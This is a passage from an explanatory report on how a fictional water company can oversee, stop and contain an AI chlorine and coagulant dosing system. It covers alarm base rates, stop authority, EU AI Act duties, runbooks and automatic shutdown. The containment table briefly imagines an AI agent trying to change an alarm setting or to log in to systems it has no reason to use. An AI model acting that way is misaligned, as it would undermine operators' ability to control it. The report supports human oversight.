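Northmere gets about 48 alarms a year, and about 4 of them are real, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 9% (4.2 ÷ 47.9). The chance is this low, even though the monitor catches 95% of faults, because days without a fault are so common that a 1% false alarm rate on those days produces far more false alarms than real ones. This is why CISA tells operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones.

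An alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven can still be worth acting on. Suppose switching off the AI at one works costs 20,000 for extra staff, chemicals and laboratory tests until the vendor clears the system, and prevents a loss of 2 million if the fault is real. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 20,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1%. Here the chance is about 9%, so every alarm warrants a stop. Over a year, the 48 stops cost about 960,000 and prevent losses of about 8.3 million.

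The result depends on numbers that Northmere can only estimate. If stopping prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 2%, which doesn't change the decision. The frequency of faults matters more. If the vendor improves the AI so that it has a dangerous fault on only 1 day in 10,000, but the monitor stays the same, the chance that an alarm is real falls to 0.94%. Stopping for every alarm then costs slightly more than it saves. So a company whose AI gets better also has to improve its monitor or find a cheaper way to stop.

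The calculation also treats each works separately, although alarms at several works on the same morning would suggest a shared cause.

### How false alarms wear down trust

The 44 false stops a year are spread across all the works. Each works has about four alarms a year, and almost three years pass between real ones. There is a 40% chance that a works' first ten alarms are all false. If five operators share the alarms equally, each will deal with a real one about every 14 years. An operator could reasonably conclude from experience that the alarm means nothing.

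Experiments show that people respond less often to less reliable alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms, some of them false. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if half were true, they responded to about half.

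If operators at Northmere responded to 9% of alarms, they would avoid about 44 stops a year and save about 875,000, but would also ignore 3.8 of the 4.2 real faults that the monitor caught, at a cost of about 7.6 million.

False alarms can also damage trust more than missed faults do. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) distinguished compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when it is silent. In their experiment, a system prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more than one that missed faults, which appeared to reduce only reliance.

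Experienced staff may cope better than students in a laboratory. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings of possible collisions at US control centres and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They often acted before the alert sounded because they were watching the aircraft themselves. At Northmere, about 91% of alarms are false, and operators have less chance to act before an alarm because they cannot see chlorine or judge a dose by eye.

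A quick second test would help. Suppose an operator can take a hand-held reading that is as accurate as the monitor, with errors independent of the monitor's. If it confirms the alarm, the chance of a real fault rises from 9% to 90%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the works can keep the AI running. False stops across the company would fall from 44 a year to fewer than one.

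However, the second test wrongly clears about one real fault every five years, which costs about 0.4 million a year on average. Testing first saves roughly 0.9 million a year on false stops, so it is worthwhile if the process can wait for the result. If it can't, the operator should switch to the fallback first and test afterwards. Northmere should also tell its operators in advance that about one alarm in eleven will be real, and later tell them what each alarm turned out to be.

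### Who may switch off the AI

Stop authority is the right, given in advance to a named role, to switch off an AI system without further approval. The time available largely determines who should have it. In the earlier underdosing example, chlorine takes 15 minutes to fall from the alarm level of 0.8 milligrams per litre to 0.5, where the safety instrumented system closes the valve. Properly dosed water takes 10 minutes to reach the outlet, so someone must switch to the fallback within five minutes of the alarm to keep the supply running.

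The delays in this table are rough guesses for a night shift.

| Who decides | Likely delay | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | 1 to 5 minutes | Stops for a false alarm, or hesitates for fear of blame |
| Site manager | 10 to 30 minutes | Waits, because the stop comes out of the site's budget |
| Head office | An hour or more | Misjudges conditions at the plant, or stops all twelve works for a fault at one |
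| Vendor | Several hours, unless it has staff on call | Defends its product, or switches it off before the customer's fallback is ready |

Only the operator can reliably act within five minutes, so the operator must have stop authority. Northmere needs an automatic stop for faults that develop faster than that.

Head office and the vendor can also have the authority to stop the AI, because they will notice different things. A slow rise in coagulant dose over a week is hard to see from one works, but a head office engineer who compares all twelve may spot it and would have days to act. The vendor may be the first to learn that an update is faulty, so it should have to warn Northmere at once. It should withdraw the AI only if the local controllers will change to the fixed ratio when set points stop arriving. The contract should also let Northmere switch off the AI without the vendor's consent.

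Northmere should make it easier to stop the AI than to restart it, because a mistaken stop costs 20,000 and a mistaken restart could cost 2 million. Any one of these people should be able to stop it alone, and nobody should be able to cancel another person's stop by telephone. Restarting could require two people, such as the site manager and a process engineer, and a new set of hand tests.

### Pressure to keep running

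The month's accounts show the cost of a stop but not any loss it prevented, and most stops will have prevented nothing. False stops cost an average site about 73,000 a year. A site manager who has to find that money will be tempted to suggest that operators monitor the problem next time instead of stopping. Head office can remove some of that temptation by paying for all stops from a central budget of about 960,000 a year.

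The Piper Alpha disaster shows how a delayed shutdown can make an accident worse. In July 1988, an explosion on this North Sea oil platform started a fire that killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept producing after their managers knew about the fire, and oil from the connected pipelines helped feed it. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, criticised the delay in shutting them down. Both managers had to weigh an expensive shutdown against incomplete information from another platform, and a plant manager who hears of an AI fault at another site would face the same choice.

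Some industries protect staff who stop work in good faith. US rules for offshore oil and gas, written after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, require companies to let everyone on site stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. After the North American blackout of August 2003, the joint US–Canadian task force recommended protecting grid operators from liability and retaliation if they followed approved guidelines when cutting off some customers to save the rest of the network.

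The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work allows workers who face serious and imminent danger and can't reach a superior to take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others. Their employer may not penalise them for it unless they were careless or negligent. A slow coagulant fault would probably not count as imminent danger, so Northmere needs a rule of its own. It could promise that nobody will be penalised for stopping the AI after an alarm, or for any other reason they can explain, even if there was no fault. Reviews should also cover alarms after which nobody stopped the AI, because if managers only investigate stops, operators will learn that it is safer for them to do nothing.

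### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties to halt and report, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it properly. They must be able to disregard or override its output, and to use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state. This requirement covers only the AI system, so a process such as the cement kiln would still need its fallback.

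*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who must ask permission to stop the AI arguably lacks that authority. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. The article doesn't specify how probable the risk must be. An alarm that a hand test clears within minutes would probably not trigger this duty, but an alarm nobody can explain might.

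*Article 73*, also on the Commission's site, requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary, lists death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link to the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within a fixed time after it or the deployer learns of the incident:

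| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer.

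After an incident, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the AI in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Northmere can still switch to fixed-ratio dosing at once, because that doesn't change the model, but the vendor should save an exact copy of the model before trying a repair. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These may include recalls, withdrawals and sales bans, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A works could therefore need its fallback for much longer than the repair takes.

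Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 and the rules that define high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Machinery will follow its own regulation, with matching AI requirements due by 2 August 2028.

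Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply. The amendment did not postpone the article itself, and older briefings, such as one by the law firm Hunton, give August 2026 as the start of reporting.

### Whether Northmere's AI would count

These duties might not apply to Northmere's AI even if the company operated in the EU. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat AI in water supply as high-risk only if it is a safety component and a member state has formally identified the company using it as a critical entity. The guidelines class an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, but exclude systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs.

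An AI that sets chlorine doses falls between the two. It saves chemicals, but it also controls the step that makes the water safe to drink. The amended definition of a safety component includes one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", which seems to fit. The draft guidelines are narrower, with a focus on systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. Under them, companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. If Northmere builds a good fallback, it might weaken the case for classing its AI as high-risk and so avoid the legal duty to suspend it.

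The system may also be exempt because of its age. The Act will cover high-risk AI already in use before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Northmere should ask its vendor to say in advance whether an update would be a significant change.

### Comparable duties elsewhere

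Other EU law may require an earlier report. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a designated company must normally notify its authority within 24 hours of learning of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, whatever the cause.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies AI used in producing drinking water as "high-impact" and requires human oversight of such systems. California requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California law applies to developers and would not oblige a water company to stop using a model.

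American federal rules require water companies to warn their customers within 24 hours if a breach of drinking-water standards could make people ill after short exposure, whether or not AI caused the breach.

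## Runbooks: the written procedure

A runbook is a written, step-by-step procedure for one kind of incident. An operator with five minutes to switch off an AI system has no time to work out a plan, so the steps need to be ready beforehand. Companies keep several other documents that people confuse with runbooks.

| Document | Contents | Example at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response plan | Roles, authority and reporting duties for incidents of every kind | The rule that any operator may switch off the AI |
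| Playbook | What several teams do in one type of incident | How operations, IT, lawyers and the press office handle an AI failure |
| Runbook | Steps for one kind of incident on one system | How to move the dosing pumps to the fixed ratio |
| Operating procedure | Steps for routine work | How to calibrate a chlorine sensor |

Usage of "runbook" and "playbook" varies. Nelson and colleagues, in NIST's 2025 guide, define playbooks as "actionable steps or tasks for people to perform", which describes a runbook equally well. The person on shift at Northmere has to be able to find and follow the page, whatever it is called.

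### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had no procedure for stopping a faulty automated system. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares that year. The system was a conventional order router without AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

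In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started up and, without a working counter, kept trading after the orders were filled.

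Knight had warnings. Between 8:01 and when the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen didn't display the limit, and Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders.

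The technology team then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to SEC (2013).

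The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran. If it built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $51 million.

Rolling back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, and it often works. But Knight's engineers did this before they understood the fault, and they had no way of knowing what the older code would do. They could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. Northmere's runbook should therefore start by moving the pumps to the fixed ratio. The vendor can roll back the model later, when a mistake will no longer reach the water.

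### The parts of a runbook

The trigger is the condition under which the operator starts the procedure. It should be a numerical limit on a reading, such as "chlorine below 0.8 milligrams per litre", because two operators may disagree about whether the AI is "behaving abnormally". The screen should show the limit next to the reading, which it didn't at Knight. Northmere should also let operators start the procedure when something looks wrong to them, since no list of readings will be complete.

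The first action should be a single physical step that does little harm if the alarm is false. At Northmere, the operator turns one switch. The next step should be to confirm that the switch worked by checking what the pumps are delivering.

The runbook also has to state who is in charge. The operator who starts it should lead until someone in a named role takes over and tells the operator so. The page should list roles rather than staff names, which go out of date, and a telephone number that somebody always answers.

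The runbook then lists the containment options from least to most disruptive, with the reading at which the operator moves from each one to the next. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure can last. They distinguish an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours from a temporary one that can stay for two weeks. Northmere can run on the fixed ratio for weeks, but closing the outlet valve leaves it with at most 12 hours of stored water.

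Evidence is easy to lose in an AI failure. For a predictive model, Northmere needs to record the model's version, its inputs, the set points it sent and any changes the operators made. One set of doses every five minutes makes only 288 records a day at each works, so Northmere could keep all of this data permanently.

Responders have more records to save when an incident involves a language model or agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends recording the user's prompts, the model's standing instructions, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and its raw output.

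The coalition also advises making forensic copies before containment. That is sensible when the danger is a slow data leak, but a waterworks may not have time. Northmere can contain the failure first and save the evidence afterwards, because the switch leaves the model unchanged. The vendor may delete old inputs automatically or start a repair, so somebody has to call quickly and ask it to hold off on both.

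The runbook should say who calls the vendor and who calls the regulator. Legal deadlines usually run from when the company learned of the incident, so the operator should write down the time of the first alarm. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says companies covered by NIS2, the EU's cyber-security directive, may already have to report AI incidents that affect essential services. An operator at three in the morning can't work out whether that requirement applies, so the runbook should assign that decision to someone who can.

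### A one-page runbook for Northmere

The page below uses the limits and fallback doses from earlier sections, plus a few invented ones. Doses, ratios and chlorine readings are in milligrams per litre.

**Dosing AI wrong or absent**

| Step | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Start if | Anyone | Chlorine at the outlet is below 0.8 or above 2.0. Or no new set point has arrived for 10 minutes. Or the coagulant dose is below 15, above 60, or more than 25% away from the formula. Or the dosing looks wrong for any reason you can explain. If the only sign is a gap between the coagulant dose and the formula, do a jar test first. |
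| 1. Within 5 minutes | Operator | Turn the dosing switch from AI to RATIO. You do not need permission. Chlorine is preset to 2.2. Set coagulant to 20 for clear water, 30 for cloudy, 50 for very muddy. |
| 2. Straight away | Operator | Check the pumps. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, chlorine should read 1.1 kilograms an hour and coagulant 10, 15 or 25. If the pumps have not changed, pull out the yellow network cable and check again. |
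| 3. 15 minutes after the switch | Operator | Test chlorine by hand at the outlet. From 0.8 to 2.0: stay on RATIO and test every hour. Outside that range: change the chlorine ratio by 0.5 and test again in 15 minutes. Below 0.5, above 3.0, or still out of range at the second test: close the outlet valve and supply from the tank. |
| 4. Within 30 minutes | Operator | Call the duty engineer, who takes charge and checks the other eleven works. Leave all computers on. Write down the time of the first alarm, the flow, the cloudiness of the river and all chlorine readings. |
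| 5. Within 1 hour | Duty engineer | Call the vendor. Ask it to save the model and its data, and to change nothing. Export the last seven days of inputs and set points. |
| 6. Same day | Site manager | Call the regulator if unsafe water may have reached customers, or if the supply failed. |
| 7. Return to AI | Site manager and process engineer | Complete the return tests. Both sign. Nobody may turn the switch back before then. |

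The operator needs only the first four steps. Disconnecting the yellow cable in step 2 works because the local controller switches to the fixed ratio when set points stop arriving. The 15-minute wait in step 3 gives properly dosed water time to reach the outlet. An operator who tested sooner would be measuring water dosed by the AI and might add too much chlorine.

Northmere should keep a paper copy of the runbook beside each dosing panel, since a network fault could make an electronic one unavailable. The date on the copy should match the date on the master version, because a page with last year's doses is dangerous. Northmere will need a rehearsal to find out whether a tired operator can follow the runbook alone.

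### Returning the AI to service

Nelson and colleagues recommend that a company check restored systems, repair the root cause before using them again, and then monitor their performance. They also recommend setting criteria for declaring the recovery over. An AI failure may have no identifiable root cause, so a company that insisted on finding one might never switch the AI back on. A company under pressure to save money might instead accept a vague assurance from the vendor.

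Northmere can match its tests to what the engineers found. If hand tests show the water was fine all along, and the engineers trace the alarm to a dirty sensor, the AI can return the same day. If the AI was wrong, or nobody can explain the alarm, the AI should first run in the background. The vendor's service keeps sending doses, but the pumps don't act on them. Engineers compare these doses with the formula and with jar tests.

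Fourteen days would be a reasonable period. In that time, under the same assumptions as before, the cumulative chart would catch more than 99% of faults that add 3 milligrams per litre to the coagulant dose, and would have about a 3% chance of raising a false alarm on a healthy system.

This test works better for coagulant than for chlorine. The AI adjusts chlorine according to the reading at the outlet, but while it runs in the background, the fixed ratio sets the actual dose, so the reading doesn't show the effect of the dose the AI chose. The test would also miss a fault that appears only in floods if all fourteen days were dry. The vendor should therefore run the repaired model on the saved inputs from the day of the failure and show Northmere the resulting doses.

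A language model would need many such replays, because its output varies. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt one time in 20, it has a 36% chance of passing 20 replays in a row (0.95²⁰). The company would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of catching a fault that frequent.

The return to service should take place in daylight, at one plant, with an engineer present. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory exercise in which maintenance staff test the equipment and operators print the restart procedures before they start the production line again. Engineers, security analysts and maintenance staff watch the line until it is running steadily.

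### Procedures that start from symptoms

Northmere's runbook does not require the operator to work out why the AI failed. Nuclear plants adopted procedures like this after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it.

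The operators' training led them to expect a leak to lower the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level rose instead, because of where the leak was. The operators concluded that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

Emergency procedures at the time were mostly event-based. Operators decided which accident they were facing, such as a leak or a broken steam-generator tube, and then opened the procedure for it. If they misjudged the accident, they followed the wrong procedure. A combination of faults might not match any procedure.

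The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made nuclear plants rewrite their emergency operating procedures. Its 1982 guidelines, NUREG-0899, called for procedures that operators could use without first diagnosing the event. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators check six safety functions in order of importance, beginning with whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling. If one is failing, they work to restore it, whatever the cause.

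This approach suits AI failures because many causes produce the same symptom. Chlorine at Northmere could fall because of a bad update, drift, tampering or a change in the river, and using the fixed ratio is the right first response to all of them.

Symptom-based procedures depend on accurate readings, and a chlorine sensor that reads high could hide the symptom. After Three Mile Island, the commission also required plants to install instruments that directly showed whether relief valves were open. The hand test in Northmere's runbook serves the same purpose.

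Westinghouse plants also kept event-based procedures for accidents that operators can identify with confidence, because a specific response is often better when the diagnosis is right. Northmere might likewise write a second runbook for confirmed intrusions. An intruder could have changed the ratio stored in the local controller, so staff would have to check the fallback before relying on it.

### What the published frameworks offer

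Several organisations publish guidance that a company could use as a starting point. The standards consortium OASIS Open presented the framework of its Coalition for Secure AI project in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Of the three frameworks compared here, it is the most specific about AI. It lists who does what, which data to log and how to contain each type of language-model system, for example by resetting its memory or disabling an agent's tools.

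The coalition tells companies to prepare for drift as well as attacks, but all six of its sample playbooks cover attacks. The one for prompt injection begins by scanning for hidden instructions and ends if the scan finds none, so it would miss a model that gives dangerous advice for some other reason. The coalition's response plan also covers only language models and the systems around them, which excludes a predictive dosing model.

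In the coalition's example division of responsibility, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, and the legal department gives advice. That could work for an office chatbot, but on a night shift at a waterworks, those consultations would take several times longer than the five minutes available.

Nelson and colleagues do the opposite and leave out most of the detail. They explain that techniques now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one document to describe them. They want organisations to have a policy that states who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and written procedures for the most common incidents. Their NIST guide is useful for checking that a company's plan is complete, but an operator could not follow it during an incident.

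The guide by Powell and colleagues, which NIST released as a draft in May 2026, comes closest to plant conditions. It describes three simulated attacks on a small production line with a conveyor and a robot. In the first, an infected USB drive puts a hostile message on the control screen, and the operator can no longer start or stop the line from there. Staff meet, look up the severity in their response plan and find that the plan authorises the operator to shut the line down. They stop the conveyor but leave every computer on, which preserves the evidence. They then unplug the plant from the office network, trace the infected file, replace the screen with a spare and restore its software from a backup.

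Holding the meeting before the shutdown is acceptable only because the line can keep running safely without its screen. The guide also assumes that the company has already written its response plan and that the owner has approved the responses. That preparation is the hardest part for a company starting from nothing.

| | Coalition for Secure AI | Nelson and colleagues | Powell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
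| Scope | Language models and agents | Cyber-security incidents in any organisation | Three attacks on a laboratory production line |
| Who stops the system | AI engineer, under an incident commander | Whoever the company's policy names | Operator, as the response plan allows |
| Evidence | Prompts, outputs, model versions, tool calls | Incident data and a record of how staff handled it | Logs and copies of the affected computers |
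| Return to service | In stages, with tests and leadership's approval | After checks against set criteria | From clean backups, with a supervised restart |
| Gap for a dosing failure | No instructions for keeping a physical process safe | No step-by-step instructions | No AI, and no faults without an attacker |

Northmere could take its list of evidence from the coalition, its policy from NIST's 2025 guide and its restart procedure from the draft. It would still have to write its own instructions for the first 15 minutes, the most urgent part.

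Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how many industrial companies have a written procedure for AI failures. The World Economic Forum's 37%, mentioned earlier, covers only security evaluation, and a company can evaluate security and still have no instructions for staff to follow when an AI system fails.

### Evidence that written procedures help

The best evidence for written procedures comes from operating theatres. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 surgical teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team handled about half of its emergencies with a checklist and the rest from memory. Every team did better with the checklists. Overall, the teams missed 23% of the critical steps when working from memory and 6% when they had a checklist.

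These error rates compound over a procedure. If an operator has a 23% chance of missing each of five urgent steps, the chance of completing them all is 0.77⁵, or 27%. At 6%, it is 73%. This is only a rough guide because real mistakes are not independent, but it suggests that even a good page should contain few urgent steps.

Conditions in the trial were much like those in an industrial plant. The emergencies were rare and urgent, and competent staff forgot things under pressure. Each team was tested both with and without the checklists, so the results cannot be explained by better teams happening to get them.

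Other parts carry over less well. The teams knew when they had a checklist, and some of the researchers had helped develop the checklists. The trial measured completed steps in a simulator, so it can't show how many patients would have lived. A surgical team also has someone who can read the list aloud, while a Northmere operator may be alone. Above all, the researchers wrote the checklists for the emergencies they then simulated. The trial shows that people follow a suitable procedure better when it is in front of them, but it provides no evidence about failures that the procedure's writers didn't expect.

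### Finding the gaps

After each incident, a company can improve its runbook by comparing it with what staff actually did. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) gave part of this work to AI agents. They studied an online data-reporting service with eight engineers for 17 weeks, covering 232 incident tickets.

In the first eight weeks, an agent read each new ticket, searched the runbooks and posted advice, usually within about 36 seconds. In the remaining nine weeks, a second process also compared the agent's advice with the actual solution after engineers closed a ticket. It then suggested runbook changes, which a person had to approve.

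The engineers liked the system, but the results don't show that the search for gaps helped. By the paper's weekly counts, the engineers made 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets in the first phase (0.36 per ticket) and 21 changes for 155 tickets in the second (0.14 per ticket). Tickets raised by automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The results don't show that the agents made things worse either, because the study had no baseline from before the agents were in use and the engineers were busier in the second phase. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now well out of date, and a current model might do better.

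The runbooks also grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000. An operator with five minutes can't use a collection of that size, though engineers with a search tool and several days can. If Northmere used an agent this way, every line added to the front page should replace an existing one. In the study, the agent suggested checking a log file that did not exist, and a human reviewer caught the mistake. A wrong dose on Northmere's page could do much more damage, so a process engineer should approve each change.

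### Failures that nobody has seen before

A runbook covers only the failures its writers thought of, and Nelson and colleagues accept that no organisation can write detailed procedures for every situation. D'Antonio and Xie saw this when a faulty internal software library caused an incident that no runbook described. The agent found a page that was only loosely related and did not help. An engineer solved the problem by intuition and wrote a new runbook afterwards.

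The objection is strongest against procedures that begin with a diagnosis. An AI failure with a new cause may still show up as low chlorine, and Northmere's operator would respond correctly without knowing that the cause was new. If the symptom is also new, the operator can use the last trigger on the page, which is that the dosing looks wrong, and switch to the fixed ratio. Operators will sometimes be mistaken, and each mistake costs about 20,000.

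A failure that also disables the fallback is harder to handle. If the flow meter is wrong, for example, the fixed ratio will also give the wrong dose. The operator then follows the page's instruction to close the outlet valve, which gives the engineers up to 12 hours to find an answer that nobody has written down. They will need to understand the process well enough to improvise.

A runbook can also do harm if people keep following it after it has stopped working. The operators at Three Mile Island kept relying on their training about water levels while other instruments indicated a leak. Northmere's page therefore requires the operator to stop adjusting the ratio after two failed chlorine tests, close the valve, and leave the next decision to the duty engineer.

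## Containment without waiting for a person

Northmere's runbook works only if an operator notices the alarm and has time to act. With containment automation, a machine contains the failure without waiting for a human decision. At Northmere, the local controller already switches to the fixed ratio when set points stop arriving, and the safety instrumented system closes the outlet valve when chlorine goes out of range. Operators can also automate milder actions, such as capping a dose, and more drastic ones, such as cutting a works off from every network.

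### The time budget

Whether a plant needs an automatic response depends on its process safety time, the time between a dangerous failure and the harm it causes if nobody acts. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, takes its definition from the standard IEC 61508 and adds that a safety instrumented system should respond in time even under the worst conditions.

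Suppose the AI at one of Northmere's works sets a coagulant dose of 55 milligrams per litre on a day when the river water needs 30. The dose is within the fixed bounds of 15 to 60, and the safety instrumented system measures only chlorine. Water takes 30 minutes to travel from the coagulant pump to the outlet valve, then goes to customers.

The monitor checks every five minutes and raises an alarm because the dose is more than 25% above the formula. The runbook requires a 20-minute jar test before the operator acts on that sign alone. Changing the pumps to the fixed ratio and closing the outlet valve by hand takes another 10 minutes.

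| Minutes | By hand | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 20 | 0 |
| Switching and closing the valve | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 6 |
| Left over from 30 | −5 | 24 |

An operator working by hand closes the valve five minutes too late, and about 42 cubic metres of badly treated water get past it (500 × 5 ÷ 60). The automatic system finishes with 24 minutes to spare. Correcting the pump would not have been enough in either case, because that doesn't fix water that has already been dosed. Even after the automatic stop, the works contains 50 cubic metres of badly dosed water, six minutes' worth, which staff have to drain before they reopen the valve.

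The automatic system saves time by skipping the jar test, so it will sometimes act on a false alarm. Northmere can tolerate that because the storage tank supplies customers while the operator does the test. Twenty minutes of normal demand uses about 170 cubic metres from a tank that holds 6,000.

An operator who skipped the jar test could finish in about 15 minutes, which is also fast enough. But that assumes the operator hears the alarm at once and isn't at the far end of the site. Regulators differ on how far a plant may rely on an operator acting quickly. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for Britain's nuclear inspectors, safety systems should keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator.

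HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which covers chemical, oil and gas sites, lets companies count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard. If a company claims that this response cuts a risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE treats the sensor, alarm, person and valve together as a safety instrumented system, with the testing and paperwork that involves. Akintoye and Harrow write in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that designers too often neglect both the process safety time and the time an operator needs.

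Some processes leave people enough time to contain a problem without automation. In February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor moving by itself on a control screen. According to AIChE's *Cybersecurity and Plant Operations*, an intruder was trying to raise the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. CyOTE (2025), a US programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment, reports that officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply.

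### Allowing for wear

Northmere's six minutes out of 30 could lengthen, because equipment slows down as it ages. A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should finish within half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, explains the spare half as an allowance for valves that begin to stick and sensors that respond more slowly. It covers a slowdown of about 7% a year for ten years, which would increase Northmere's six minutes to about 12.

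Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary and prefers to estimate the slowdown for each part. Until tests give better figures, Dearden suggests 0.5% a year for electrical parts, 2% for valves and sensors in clean conditions, and 7% where deposits or corrosion are likely. Coagulant is sticky, so Northmere should start with 7% for any valve that handles it. Dearden suggests testing after perhaps 3, 6 and 12 months to measure how fast a part is actually slowing down.

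Dearden also measures the process safety time from when a reading crosses its limit, because people may not know when the failure began. Measuring from that point is more practical for AI drift, which often has no clear start.

### From limits to shutdown

The table lists the main forms of automated containment from mildest to most severe. Handing the pumps to a simple controller, as in the Simplex architecture, would fall somewhere in the middle.

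| Form | Possible trigger at Northmere | What keeps running | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on output or rate of change | The AI requests a dose outside 15 to 60, or a sudden jump | The AI and the pumps, within the limits | It ends when the AI's requests return to the permitted range |
| Refusal of a single action | An agent tries to change an alarm setting | The agent and the rest of its work | A person approves the action |
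| Return to an earlier model version | After an update, doses stray further from the formula than before | The AI service, on the older model | The vendor reinstalls the new version once it has repaired it |
| Withdrawal of an agent's credentials | An agent tries to log in to a system it has no reason to use | The plant and the model, but the agent can't act on other systems | Staff issue new credentials with fewer permissions |
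| Network isolation | An intruder or agent has reached the plant's network | Local controllers, on the fixed ratio | Staff check the systems and reconnect them one link at a time |
| Shutdown | Chlorine falls below 0.5 or rises above 3 | Supply from the storage tank, for up to 12 hours | Staff restart the works and test the water |

Limits can also be physical. After the Oldsmar incident, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* recommended safeguards that work even if an attacker controls the computers, such as a small chemical pump, a small chemical reservoir or gearing on the valves. Suppose Northmere chooses a coagulant pump that can deliver at most 36 kilograms an hour, enough for a dose of 60 milligrams per litre at a flow of 600 cubic metres an hour. If a misplaced decimal then sets the dose to 300 milligrams per litre at a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, the pump can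 dose at most 72 milligrams per litre.

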